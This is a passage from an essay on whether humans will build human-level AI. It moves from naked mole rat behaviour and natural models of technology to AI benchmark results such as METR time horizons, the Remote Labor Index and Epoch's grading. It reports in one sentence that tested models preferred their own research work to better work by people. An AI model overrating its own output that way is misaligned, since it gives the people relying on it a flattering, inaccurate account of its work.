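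Individual mole rats also have settled habits. Yamakawa, Ezaki and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative and systematic behavioral profiling reveals social complexity in eusocial naked mole-rats*, microchipped 102 animals from five captive colonies and tracked them around nine connected boxes for 30 days. They sorted each animal's behaviour each day into one of seven types. Breeders fell into one type, marked by frequent but short rests, on 86 per cent of days, and non-breeders were spread over the other six. Of the 101 animals analysed, 96 kept to the same type more consistently than chance would explain.

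Each colony also has its own dialect. In *Cultural transmission of vocal dialect in the naked mole-rat* (2021), Barker, Veviurko and colleagues recorded 36,190 soft greeting chirps from 166 animals in seven colonies. A program trained on features such as pitch and duration could tell which colony a chirp came from. The mole rats apparently could too, since they answered recordings from their own colony more often than foreign ones. They did so even when the chirps were artificial and had the colony's typical sound but didn't match any individual member.

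Barker and colleagues moved three pups into foreign colonies to find out whether mole rats learn their dialect, and tested them more than six months later. There were five possible colonies, so guessing would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. The program matched the three pups to their foster colonies at rates of 95.5, 68.4 and 59.1 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent for two pups that had stayed where they were born. Three pups is a very small sample, but genes are unlikely to explain why they sounded like their foster colonies.

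### Could mole rats become more intelligent?

The astrobiologist Schulze-Makuch (2019), in *The Naked Mole-Rat*, argues that the species has an unexpected potential for greater intelligence. Naked mole rats have smaller brains than expected for rodents of their size, and fewer neurons, which counts against this. He replies that the ratio of brain to body size is a poor guide to intelligence. Whales and dolphins have low ratios partly because blubber makes them heavy, and birds have more neurons per gram of brain than mammals do.

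Schulze-Makuch then lists features that mole rats share with more intelligent animals. They are playful, live a long time and grow new neurons well into adulthood. Some captive animals hold a wood shaving or a piece of tuber husk behind their front teeth while gnawing, apparently to avoid breathing in debris. When they find a large tuber, which may weigh more than 30 kilograms, they eat part of the inside and plug the hole with soil so the plant can regrow. He calls this an early form of farming. He also thinks a long-lived queen could pass useful habits on to many litters, because mole rats from stable colonies become better parents than those from unstable ones.

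He compares naked mole rats, mice and humans on seven factors thought to matter for the development of intelligence. Humans have six, naked mole rats have five, and mice have none. Mole rats lack only a large brain and language. They score so close to humans that the list clearly either omits most of what it takes to build a computer or gives far too little weight to language and brain size.

Some of the evidence is also less impressive than it sounds. In *Surprisingly long survival of premature conclusions about naked mole-rat biology*, Braude, Holtze and colleagues (2021) reviewed 28 popular beliefs about the species that they consider myths. They point out that the three-kilometre burrow was an estimate from radio tracking and partial excavation, and that other researchers have dug up 2,245 metres of a giant mole rat's burrow. The naked mole rat's 17 calls include five that only pups make.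 Adults therefore have 12, fewer than the 16 of adult giant mole rats and the 13 of adult Ansell's mole rats, whose families are far smaller. Braude and colleagues also doubt that the non-breeders form distinct castes of workers.

Buffenstein, Amoroso and many other mole-rat researchers objected to much of this review in *The naked truth* (2021). They argued that the burrows are exceptionally long for such small animals, and that living in large groups probably did help to shape the animals' calls. But they agreed that nobody has conclusive evidence of worker castes. The later tracking study doesn't settle whether castes exist, because it recorded where the animals were, not what work they did, and its six types of non-breeder have no sharp boundaries between them.

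Schulze-Makuch doesn't expect mole rats to become more intelligent under present conditions, because strong teeth are more useful to them underground than better brains. He imagines a disaster, such as an asteroid impact, that makes the Earth's surface barely habitable for a long time. Mole rats might survive it in their burrows and later move up to the surface, where a more varied environment could favour intelligence. Something similar happened after the impact that helped to end the dinosaurs. Many of the mammals alive before it were small, nocturnal and rodent-like, and humans descend from mammals that survived.

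Even if this happened again, it wouldn't show that a species with some level of intelligence will eventually build a machine that matches it. The animals that eventually built something would be a new species with a new level of intelligence, just as people are not Cretaceous mammals. Those mammals never built a machine that matched their own intelligence.

### What people have that other species lack

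Mole rats aren't very intelligent, but much more intelligent animals don't build machines either. Schulze-Makuch remarks that the orca is intelligent but can only make waves, while the clumsy mole rat digs long tunnels. Termites build mounds that are as large for them as skyscrapers are for people, and air flowing through the mounds keeps them cool. Researchers disagree about how much of social insects' behavior is instinctive, but no termite colony has gone on to design a different kind of building. Neither intelligence nor skill at construction seems to be enough for a species to build machines, so the missing premise has to describe something that people have and these animals lack.

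Language is the most obvious candidate for what sets humans apart from other species. A honeybee can use its dance to tell other bees the direction and distance of food, but not to warn them about a predator on the way. People can describe things they have never seen, including machines that don't exist yet, and can explain why the last attempt to build one failed.

Language also makes cumulative culture much easier. Culture is cumulative when each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and improves on it, until the group can do things that no member could have invented alone. This requires learning from others, and the fostered pups show that people are not the only animals that can do that. *Vocal production learning in mammals revisited* describes similar learning in goats, and more dramatic changes to calls in whales, seals, elephants and bats.

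*Crowd vocal learning induces vocal dialects in bats* shows how such learning can work in a crowd. The researchers caught pregnant Egyptian fruit bats in Israel and put them in three soundproofed chambers, where they gave birth to groups of five, five and four pups. For a year, loudspeakers played the calls of other bats to imitate a roost of about 100 to 200 adults, and the researchers varied the pitch. The mothers left a few weeks after weaning. The pitch of the pups' own calls came to reflect the calls they had heard from the crowd, and not only those of their mothers.

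The bats and the mole rats both acquired a tradition, but neither experiment shows a tradition improving. A pup that adopts its foster colony's chirp has swapped one dialect for another that works equally well. Demonstrating cumulative culture would require a chain of learners, each taught by the one before, in which the last animal did the task better than one that had started from nothing. Some animals may have modest cumulative traditions, but no species besides humans has built up anything comparable to mathematics or metalworking, in which a student starts from thousands of years of other people's improvements.

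People also make tools for making other tools. A chimpanzee can make a tool to dig out termites, but it uses that tool to get food, not to make another tool. Factories make computer chips using machines that were built by other machines and designed on computers containing earlier chips. Similarly, a scientific theory tested on one problem can guide work on another. Mole rats have neither science nor tools for making tools, and their habitat, poor dexterity and eyesight, and lack of control over fire would make it hard to start developing them.

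Division of labour is less clearly unique to people, since mole rats share out work too. But most members of a colony could do most of its work, while human specialists spend years learning skills that almost nobody else has. People also cooperate on a larger scale and with strangers. Philosophy Now's *Were as Smart as the Universe Gets* contrasts this with naked mole rats, whose stable societies it attributes partly to intense inbreeding. That explanation is out of date. According to Braude and colleagues, the early genetic evidence came mostly from a population that a few animals had recently founded, and a later study of dozens of colonies found no inbreeding north of Kenya's Athi River. Human cooperation is still different, because a mole-rat colony is a family and most of the people who make a chip never meet.

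With these additions, the missing premise is roughly that humans can pool and accumulate knowledge and turn it into increasingly capable machines. This explains well enough why people build computers and mole rats don't, but it doesn't prove that people can build machines as intelligent as themselves. There is only one technological species to study, so nobody can say which items on the list were essential, or whether building human-level AI requires something else that people, like mole rats, lack.

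The list also includes things that people have not always had. For most of their history, humans had brains much like those of people today but no writing, factories or science. Anyone judging them by their machines then would have badly underestimated them. So mole rats' lack of language and nimble hands is stronger evidence about their future than the fact that they have built nothing so far. For the same reason, what people have built so far may be a poor guide to the most they can do.

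### Whether a species can build its own equal

People might have all these advantages and still be unable to make anything as intelligent as themselves. Chalmers considers a limit of this kind when he discusses whether human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than any person. An opponent could say that the limits on people's capacity to create intelligence happen to lie exactly at the human level. He sees little reason to believe this but thinks it deserves a mention.

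A limit would threaten step 3 only if it were below the human level, since people could still build human-level AI if the limit were exactly at that level. A limit below the human level is also harder to dismiss, because it could fall anywhere between the most capable machine people have made and a human being, whereas a limit exactly at the human level would be a strange coincidence. Each more capable machine narrows that range, but there could still be a limit within what remains.

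Intuitively, a species might be unable to build minds as intelligent as its own, because a designer has to understand the design and a mind may be too complicated for any mind of the same kind to understand. This would be a serious problem for one person working alone. But thousands of people can build an airliner that none of them fully understands, because each understands a part and relies on what earlier engineers wrote down. Chalmers himself suggests that a brain in a sophisticated enough environment becomes part of an "extended mind" that can do far more than the brain could alone. A whole research community, with its libraries and computers, would build human-level AI, and it might need to match the intelligence of only one of its members.

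That last advantage depends on how human-level AI is defined. If it means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, many people are trying to build something that matches one of them. If it means a system that matches the best people at every task, as in AI Impacts' definition, humanity is trying to match the combined abilities of all its members, and its numbers no longer help in the same way. It still has the advantage of time, because researchers two centuries from now could use everything learned in between to match what people can do today.

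Automated search is another way around the limit, because it can produce intelligence without anyone understanding that intelligence, as natural selection did. Chalmers notes that evolution could count as less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, through reproduction, variation and selection, but he sets it aside because he means something more direct by "creation". A computer search is somewhere between evolution and direct creation, because people choose what the program may vary and how to score the results. They then only need to recognise a good performance, which is often much easier than designing something that can produce it.

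Neither answer removes the worry completely. Collective effort helps only if the work adds up, and mole rats would not invent calculus however many of them dug or for however long. Human work has added up so far, but there could be ideas that no human brain can grasp, however many people share the problem. A search could get past such a limit only if its designers had allowed it to try the right kind of system and could score its progress. Progress is easy to score in a game with a clear winner, but much harder in something like deciding which scientific question deserves ten years of work, where the answer may take decades to show. Human intelligence alone therefore can't rule out a limit, though none of this is evidence that one exists.

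Chalmers also allows that intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems may not go together. A different objection to his argument about ever more intelligent machines is that there is no single thing called intelligence to measure. He replies that the argument can rest instead on a particular ability, such as programming, that helps those who have it create systems with more of it. Step 3 is also better understood in terms of a particular ability, that of making intelligent machines. The best evidence of how good people are at this is what they have already made.

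The case that humans will build human-level AI therefore rests on their technological record as well as their intelligence. Suppose a species in the sea were as intelligent as people and had a rich language, but had no hands and no fire. Its members could point to their own brains as proof that such intelligence is possible, as people do, but they would have far less reason to expect to build it.

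## How other natural examples have served as guides to technology

People have tried to match many things in nature besides their own brains. The argument from human existence is one of a class of arguments that people will eventually do X because something in nature does X. If such predictions have mostly come true, that is some reason to believe that people will eventually build human-level AI.

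In 1976, Moravec generalized from these examples, arguing that anything that has evolved can't be impossibly hard for us to design. He reasoned that evolution and engineering both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine them. Both have to work in stages because trying every combination of parts at once would take far too long.

The rule is literally false, because nobody can build a housefly. It has to be a prediction about what technology could eventually do, and that prediction needs its own evidence. The memo *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* adds that evolution could not reach some possible designs. Engineers may therefore have options that evolution lacked, and in several of the cases below they needed them.

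### Birds and powered flight

Birds made it obvious that something heavier than air can fly, and for centuries would-be aviators copied them with flapping wings. Flapping both holds a bird up and drives it forward. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a machine that separated these functions, with a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust, and successful aeroplanes have followed that plan. The Wright brothers still learned from birds. They watched buzzards twist their wing tips to keep their balance, and they built wings that twisted too. Their aeroplane flew in December 1903, 120 years after people began flying in balloons, which use a method that no bird uses.

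Birds were weaker evidence for the possibility of human flight than they now seem. In the early 1900s the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so a design that works for a bird may fail for anything big enough to carry a person. The heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms, while the Wrights' machine weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. Newcomb underestimated what engineers could do, but he was right that birds hadn't shown that a machine could carry a person.

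Moravec thought the obstacle to flight had been a lack of power. He wrote that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, but that with enough, even a shingle will fly. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, tests this by plotting the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time. Aeroplanes arrived at about the time that engines caught up with bird muscle. The essay concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but that engines determined the decade in which it happened.

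The failure of the Wrights' rival Samuel Langley fits that conclusion. His engine was more than four times as powerful as theirs and weighed about the same, yet his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903. A good engine wasn't enough for Langley, but once such engines existed, somebody was likely to succeed soon.

In the essay, the AI equivalents of engine power are the size of a neural network and the length of its training. The essay calls the precedent weak evidence and discusses whether flight was typical. It may not have been, since flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved only once. The variable that mattered is also much easier to identify after the problem has been solved.

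I find the essay's point about complexity more persuasive than its graph.

A brain would look just as intricate even if a larger, simpler design could do the same work, because a bigger brain uses more energy and makes an animal less mobile, and natural selection favours refinements that save energy and preserve mobility. Aeroplanes flew before anyone fully understood how birds soar. Someone who cites a feature of the brain as an obstacle to AI therefore has to show both that a machine would need that feature and that engineers would struggle to supply it.

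Whether aircraft fly as efficiently as animals depends on how efficiency is measured. AI Impacts (2020) compared two animals with ten aircraft by multiplying the weight each could carry by the distance it could travel per unit of energy. A wandering albatross scored between 1.4 and 3 kilogram-metres per joule, the Wright Flyer at most 0.061 and a Boeing 747 at most 0.83. Only the Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, beat the albatross, with a score of 111.7. If weight is ignored, however, a monarch butterfly travels roughly 200 times as far as the drone on the same energy. AI Impacts chose the cases informally and treats the results as weak evidence.

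### The sun and fusion power

The sun is a more conspicuous natural example than birds, but it has been a much worse guide to technology. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium, and he wondered whether people might one day control that energy. British physicists applied for a patent on a fusion reactor in 1946, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. People have been able to cause fusion for more than 70 years, but they still cannot run a power station on it.

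The sun's method of fusion wouldn't work on Earth. Gravity holds the sun's fuel together, and the fuel reacts so slowly that a cubic metre of the core gives off only a few hundred watts, about as much as a compost heap. The sun is bright because it is enormous, but a power station needs a faster-reacting fuel, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen. It has to heat that fuel to more than 100 million degrees, several times hotter than the sun's core, and either confine it with magnets or compress it, for example with lasers.

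In 1998 Robot Books asked Moravec whether human-level robots would keep receding into the future, as fusion had. He replied that fusion now seemed only ten years away. One type of experimental machine had gone from 1 per cent to over 30 per cent of the conditions needed for net power in about three years. But no laboratory got more energy out of a fuel capsule than its lasers had put in until December 2022, when one in California got 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. Its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. In 2026 there is still no fusion power station. ITER, the international test reactor in France, is not due to run on its full fuel until 2039, under the schedule its managers announced in 2024.

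### Bacteria and fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen, but most can't use the nitrogen in air, because its atoms are bound tightly in pairs. In the 1880s the German scientists Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth showed that bacteria in the roots of peas and beans turn this nitrogen into compounds the plants can absorb. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to do the same.

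They succeeded within 15 years. Fritz Haber demonstrated a working process in 1909, and Carl Bosch's team had a factory running by 1913. The reaction is short:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃.

Nitrogen-fixing bacteria use an enzyme to convert nitrogen into ammonia at the temperature of soil. The Haber-Bosch process does this with an iron catalyst, at 400 to 500 °C and around 200 atmospheres. Bosch's colleagues found a good catalyst by testing thousands of mixtures. They couldn't have copied the enzyme, because nobody worked out its detailed structure until 1992.

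From 1905, a Norwegian factory made nitrogen compounds by passing air through an electric arc, copying lightning rather than the bacteria. The method worked but used so much electricity that Haber-Bosch replaced it. Chemists had known that people could fix nitrogen since the 1780s, when Henry Cavendish made nitric acid by sending sparks through air, so the bacteria were not the reason for thinking it possible. It was still unclear whether anyone could do it cheaply enough to feed people, and the bacteria were little help with that.

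### Ribosomes and molecular manufacturing

Ribosomes make a cell's proteins by linking small molecules called amino acids in the order that a strand of genetic material specifies. In 1981 the engineer K. Eric Drexler cited this molecular machinery as evidence that people could build machines that put molecules together with atomic precision. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers" that would position reactive molecules to build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers.

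The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, raised two objections in 2001. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there isn't room around it for enough mechanical fingers to control them all. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom being moved might stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes and enzymes build molecules reliably without them.

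In an exchange with Drexler published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and make the kinds of material found in living things, not steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his machines would work without water, by mechanically guiding reactive molecules into place. That may be possible, but ribosomes aren't an example of it. They prove that molecular machines can build proteins, and Drexler needed a further argument to show that molecular factories could build almost anything.

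Experiments have not settled either man's case. Chemists have made small molecular machines, including one that joins a few amino acids in a set order. Biologists can now design new proteins, which was the first stage of Drexler's 1981 plan, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

### Mole-rats and longer human lives

Naked mole-rats are also an example of something people want for themselves, a longer life. A rodent of their size would be expected to live six to eight years at most, but some naked mole-rats live for more than 30, and one reached 40.

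Most adult mammals become more likely to die as they age. The Gompertz-Makeham law describes the risk of death at age *t* as

h(t) = αe^(βt) + γ,

where γ is a constant background risk from things like accidents, and the other term grows exponentially at a rate set by β. In humans the growing part doubles about every eight years. Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2018), in *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age*, reported that in naked mole-rats it doesn't appear to grow at all.

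Ruby and colleagues used records from a captive collection of naked mole-rats that began with animals caught in Kenya in 1980. Of the 3,299 animals that reached adulthood at six months, only 447 had died. The others were still alive, had gone to other collections, or had been healthy when researchers killed them for study. For each age, the researchers divided the number of deaths by the total number of days they had observed animals at that age. The daily risk of death was slightly higher just after six months, then stayed below 1 in 10,000 and did not rise. Breeders had a much lower risk than non-breeders, but neither group's risk increased with age.

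If the daily risk of death stayed at 1 in 10,000, half of a group would die within about 6,900 days, or 19 years, and half of the survivors would die within another 19 years, regardless of their age. Ruby and colleagues called the species a "non-aging mammal".

The journal's reviewers thought this went too far, according to the letters published with *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age*. They accepted that the risk of death was roughly constant up to 4,400 days, or 12 years, but there were too few older animals to say much beyond that. The first draft had estimated that 5 per cent of mole-rats might live to 103, and the reviewers pointed out that the reliable data would then cover only about 12 per cent of the lifespan. Ruby and colleagues replied that a maximum lifespan makes no sense for an animal whose risk of death never rises, and that 12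 years was already twice what they would expect for its size. They removed the estimate and conceded that ageing might start later, which no amount of further observation could completely rule out.

Dammann, Scherag and colleagues (2019) also pointed out, in *Comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'*, that the records went back to 1978 but left out animals that had died before 2008. When Dammann and colleagues deleted the early deaths from their own records of a related species, its median survival rose from 8.0 years to 10.8. In *Response to comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'* (2019), Ruby and colleagues excluded everything observed before 2008 and still found that the death rate did not rise with age.

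A follow-up by Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2024), *Five years later, with double the demographic data, naked mole-rat mortality rates*, covered 6,893 adults and 755 deaths, and again found that the risk of death did not rise with age. The result held when they used only observations made after the first study's records closed. The same method showed a rising risk in two related species of mole-rat, so it can detect ageing where it occurs. But Ruby and colleagues consider the naked mole-rat result statistically robust only to about 18 years, less than half the age of their oldest animal, and all the data still come from one collection. Some 29-year-old animals had cataracts, arthritis and muscle loss, though cataracts also occur in young ones.

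Naked mole-rats undisputedly age very slowly for their size, but whether any mammal doesn't age at all is still disputed. There is no similar dispute about whether human-level intelligence is possible, because humans have it.

Mole-rats have so far been of little use as a guide to technology. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Successfully Transfer Longevity Gene, Paving the Way for Extending Human Lifespan* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave mice the mole-rat version of a gene for hyaluronan, a gel-like substance found between cells. The mice's median lifespan rose by about 4.4 per cent. Human life expectancy has risen far more, through measures such as vaccines, clean water and heart treatment, which were developed without drawing on mole-rats. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that people repeatedly outlived the upper limits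 that researchers proposed in the twentieth century, though gains have recently slowed.

### How the choice of cases affects the result

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Natural example | Human aim | Early serious work | Position in 2026 | Copied nature's method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Powered flight | 1799 | Achieved in 1903 | Partly: wings and balance, but not flapping |
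| The sun | Fusion power | 1940s | No power station | No |
| Root bacteria | Nitrogen fertiliser | 1890s | Achieved by 1913 | No |
| Ribosomes | General molecular manufacturing | 1980s | Not achieved | In part, through protein design |
| Naked mole-rats | Slower human ageing | Recent decades | Small effect in mice | Yes, in mice |

These five cases weren't chosen at random, so the two successes among them don't imply a 40 per cent success rate. Flight appears in almost every discussion of the subject because it worked and is well known. Someone who wanted to make AI look remote could instead discuss only fusion.

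Permanent failures are also almost impossible to identify. When people can't yet do something that happens in nature, the project counts as unfinished, and it can stay unfinished for centuries. Even if many such projects were hopeless, nobody could name one that had failed for good, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that these projects eventually succeed.

The mole-rat researchers had a similar difficulty, since most of their animals hadn't died when the records ended. They could still estimate the risk of death because they knew how long they had watched each animal. A historian of technology could treat unfinished projects the same way, but would need a full list of attempts, including abandoned and forgotten ones. Leaving out those failures would make success look quicker and more common than it is, just as leaving out deaths can make animals look longer-lived.

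A fairer approach would be to list what living things do and then check how much of it people have matched. Salamanders regrow lost legs, bears lie still all winter without losing much muscle, and bacteria build copies of themselves from simple nutrients. Engineers can't yet do any of these things. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* describes a project to compare evolution's designs with human ones more broadly, but lists no results yet.

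The successes also look better because people were free to choose what counted as success. Engineers wanted a bird's ability to fly and ignored the rest, so an aeroplane can't land on a twig, find its own food or lay eggs. Developers of human-level AI have much less of this freedom, because it has to include whichever cognitive tasks turn out to be hardest.

### Inventions without a natural model

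People have built some technologies without knowing of a natural example. Physicists in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, 30 years before anyone discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained the same kind of reaction about two billion years ago. Physicists built the first maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, in the early 1950s, and astronomers first detected natural masers in space in 1965. In both cases, the makers inferred from theory and measurement that the device was possible.

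Scientists built a working fission reactor four years after fission was discovered, with no known natural example to follow. The sun is a natural example of fusion, but more than a century after Eddington proposed that fusion powers the stars, no city runs on fusion power. So a technology can succeed without a natural example, and having one doesn't help much in predicting when success will come.

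A natural example can show that a technology is possible, and it does this best when it closely matches what the technology is meant to do. Bacteria make the same ammonia as a factory, but ribosomes don't build anything like Drexler's molecular assemblers. Human-level AI falls between these cases because it would perform the same tasks as the brain using different material.

In 1898, someone who knew about the bacteria could have been confident that nitrogen could be fixed in mild conditions. But they couldn't have foreseen the iron catalyst, the pressure of 200 atmospheres, or the industry's eventual use of around 1 per cent of the world's energy. The brain's low energy use may be an equally poor guide to how much energy the first human-level AI will need.

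## What existing AI systems add to the argument

Nature produced birds and brains without engineers, so a brain supports step 3 only if there is some reason to think people could match it by other means. No such reason is needed for a program that translates contracts, because people designed it and it runs on an ordinary computer. The program therefore establishes both step 2 and step 3 for that one task.

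Existing AI systems are limited evidence because they do only part of what people do. AI Impacts tries to reason from that part to the whole. It argues that existing techniques already recognise images and write human-like language at some level of performance, so it would be somewhat surprising if reaching the human level at these tasks required methods so different that people could never find them. AI Impacts considered this weak support when it published the argument in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That was fair at the time, because a method can start well and then stop improving. We can now use four more years of measurements to check whether these techniques did.

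### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works on them, since an AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

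To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *p(t)* is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

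In 2025 the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model was about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

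*Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus, May 2026) objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. At that time, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the longest horizon, about 16 hours at 50 per cent success but only about 4 hours at 80 per cent. Those two figures imply a curve with β of about 1. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. METR hasn't measured the 99 per cent horizon, because doing so would require many more short tasks, but it expects horizons at every level of reliability to grow at a similar rate.

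People also fail at some of the tasks, and ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that counting these failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Other uncertainties in the human times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

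A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are less messy than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer scores the tasks, that they involve no dealings with other people or AI systems, and that mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work. It also warns that the human completion times it uses are those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project.

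Data from inside AI companies give some idea of the difference. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the software that serves models to users (25 per cent). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his calculation, extrapolations from METR's measure would suggest tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

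Naam's argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon do months of work unaided, but a much weaker reason to expect a permanent barrier. The OpenAI figure rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same seven months.

### Freelance work and the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that someone had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects in which judges consider its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 model scored 41.3 per cent, and that two slightly less capable models scored about 21 per cent.

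Most of Fable's projects were still worse than the professional's. But the methods of October 2025 were suited to this kind of work, though someone who saw the 2.5 per cent at the time could easily have suspected otherwise.

The most striking single results are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been unproven since 1859. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

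A human mathematician took part, so the machine didn't work alone. The result also goes far beyond what human-level AI requires, since no person had achieved it before. A system can outperform every human at one task and still not be human-level because it does worse than people at another.

### Judgement, reliability and sight

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand, and no model's work on any task met the standard they expect of a colleague. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred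 their own work to better work by people.

This can be reconciled with the freelance results, because a freelancer gets written instructions and delivers a finished product, whereas an employee also has to know what the organisation cares about and notice when the instructions are wrong. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre for Epoch. Most people would also fail Epoch's standard, so failing it is evidence that the models don't match experts, but not that they fall short of an average person.

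METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The way developers train models probably explains part of this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This works best when a computer can check the answers, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction is a good choice. The models' designs have still improved. METR now places those from the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with clearly below it a year earlier.

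Some of the remaining failures are on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 544 questions meant to be so simple that a wrong answer from an advanced model would be surprising. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across a family.

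Much of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). A person with the same error rate would show the same drop. The pattern of errors is more informative, since visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped the models far less with pictures than with text. This looks like a specific weakness in the models' visual perception, an ability that nearly all sighted people share.

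### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith, whose argument from complex systems appeared earlier, also reject the evidence from test scores. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems that developers long used to advertise their models. The best systems scored around 80 per cent on a human-checked subset. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that subset after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. The problems and solutions were public, so they had ended up in the training data, which is called contamination.

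OpenAI had also audited 138 SWE-bench problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so some of the benchmark's errors made models look worse than they were.

A newer version, SWE-bench Pro, used some private code to limit contamination. Leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older version. Landgrebe and Smith accept that scores were lower partly because the new problems are longer and harder.

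Other evidence that test scores can overstate a model's ability comes from multiple-choice exams and user votes. When researchers hid one of the wrong answers to an exam question, some commercial models could guess the missing answer, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. With ten such versions whose scores differ only by luck, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level.

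Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. In their view, bad tests weaken the case that AI has general intelligence, but they don't show that AI lacks it, let alone that it could never have it. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed material will expose AI's limits, because models can't cope with text sequences absent from their training data.

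### Results that no training data contained

The prediction is hard to reconcile with Fable 5.2's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No earlier proof existed, so the training data couldn't have contained one, and because a computer checks a Lean proof line by line, persuasive writing can't hide a gap in it. According to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them largely on its own.

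Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they would expect computers to do well in mathematics, since its rules are explicit and never change. Their argument was about open-ended environments. This reply would preserve their argument about complex systems, but they would have to give up the general form of the prediction, because a new proof is a long sequence of text that nobody had written before.

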